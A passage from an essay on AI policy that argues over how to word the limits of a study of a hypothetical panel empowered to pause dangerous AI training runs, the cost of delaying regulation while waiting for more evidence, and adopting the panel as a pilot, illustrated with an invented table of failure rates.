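Readers will probably skip a disclaimer on page 60, and officials who want the panel will probably quote the success rate without it. Authors can make the limit harder to leave out by putting it in the finding itself. "In nine rehearsals with a company that had to obey, the panel voted to stop seven times" is clumsier than "the panel succeeded in 78% of rehearsals", but anyone who quotes it also quotes the main condition, that the company had to obey.

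Readers would also learn to ignore warnings that were identical on every study, since these wouldn't help them tell a strong study from a weak one. NASA's requirement to state the limit, the extent and the consequence helps prevent this.

A government can give the disclaimer some force by requiring officials who rely on a study to state in writing how they are using it and compare that with the permitted uses. The officials might still go ahead, but they could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

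### The cost of waiting

A company that opposes the panel could quote the study's disclaimer that the panel is not ready and ask the government to wait for better evidence.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and disasters that have never happened leave no record. They note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and they criticise an article on evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing some of its authors' ties to industry. They still regard evidence as indispensable, and conclude that governments should first adopt rules that help people find and study the risks.

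The pause panel's reporting rule is of this kind. Without compulsory reports, researchers can hardly estimate how many real incidents fall outside their scenarios, so waiting for better evidence before adopting the rule would keep the evidence poor. A government could require reports within 24 hours now, run the panel in shadow, and decide later whether to give it binding powers.

This argument makes binding powers harder to justify, because a stop order can impose large costs and an untested panel may use it badly. According to Casper and colleagues, supporters of evidence-based policy mostly want to avoid highly committal measures unless the evidence for them is compelling. A pilot that covers a few training runs, ends on a fixed date and lets the company resume training is much less committal than a permanent power, so people on both sides could reasonably accept it.

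### Adopting a procedure without calling it proven

Some procedures have to be used before anyone can test them. If a dangerous incident could happen next month, a government without a panel would have to leave the decision to the company or improvise, and nobody has proved that either works. To adopt the panel, the government only has to judge it better than these alternatives. Calling the panel proven also makes a claim about its failure rate, and people who believe that claim may behave differently.

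As an invented example, suppose companies stop 60% of dangerous training runs on their own, so 40% continue. The table shows the share that would continue with the panel in place, assuming the panel's failures are unrelated to the companies' own.

| Panel's failure rate | Companies act as before | Companies leave every decision to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 55% | 22% | 55% |

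The nine rehearsals cannot rule out that the panel fails 55% of the time. A panel with that failure rate would still nearly halve the number of dangerous runs that continue, provided companies remain as careful as before. But if companies trust the panel and stop checking for themselves, it would make matters worse than having no panel.

A minister could therefore adopt the panel and announce that nobody knows how often it will fail, that companies must still stop dangerous runs themselves, and that the government will review the rules after ten incidents or one year, whichever comes first.
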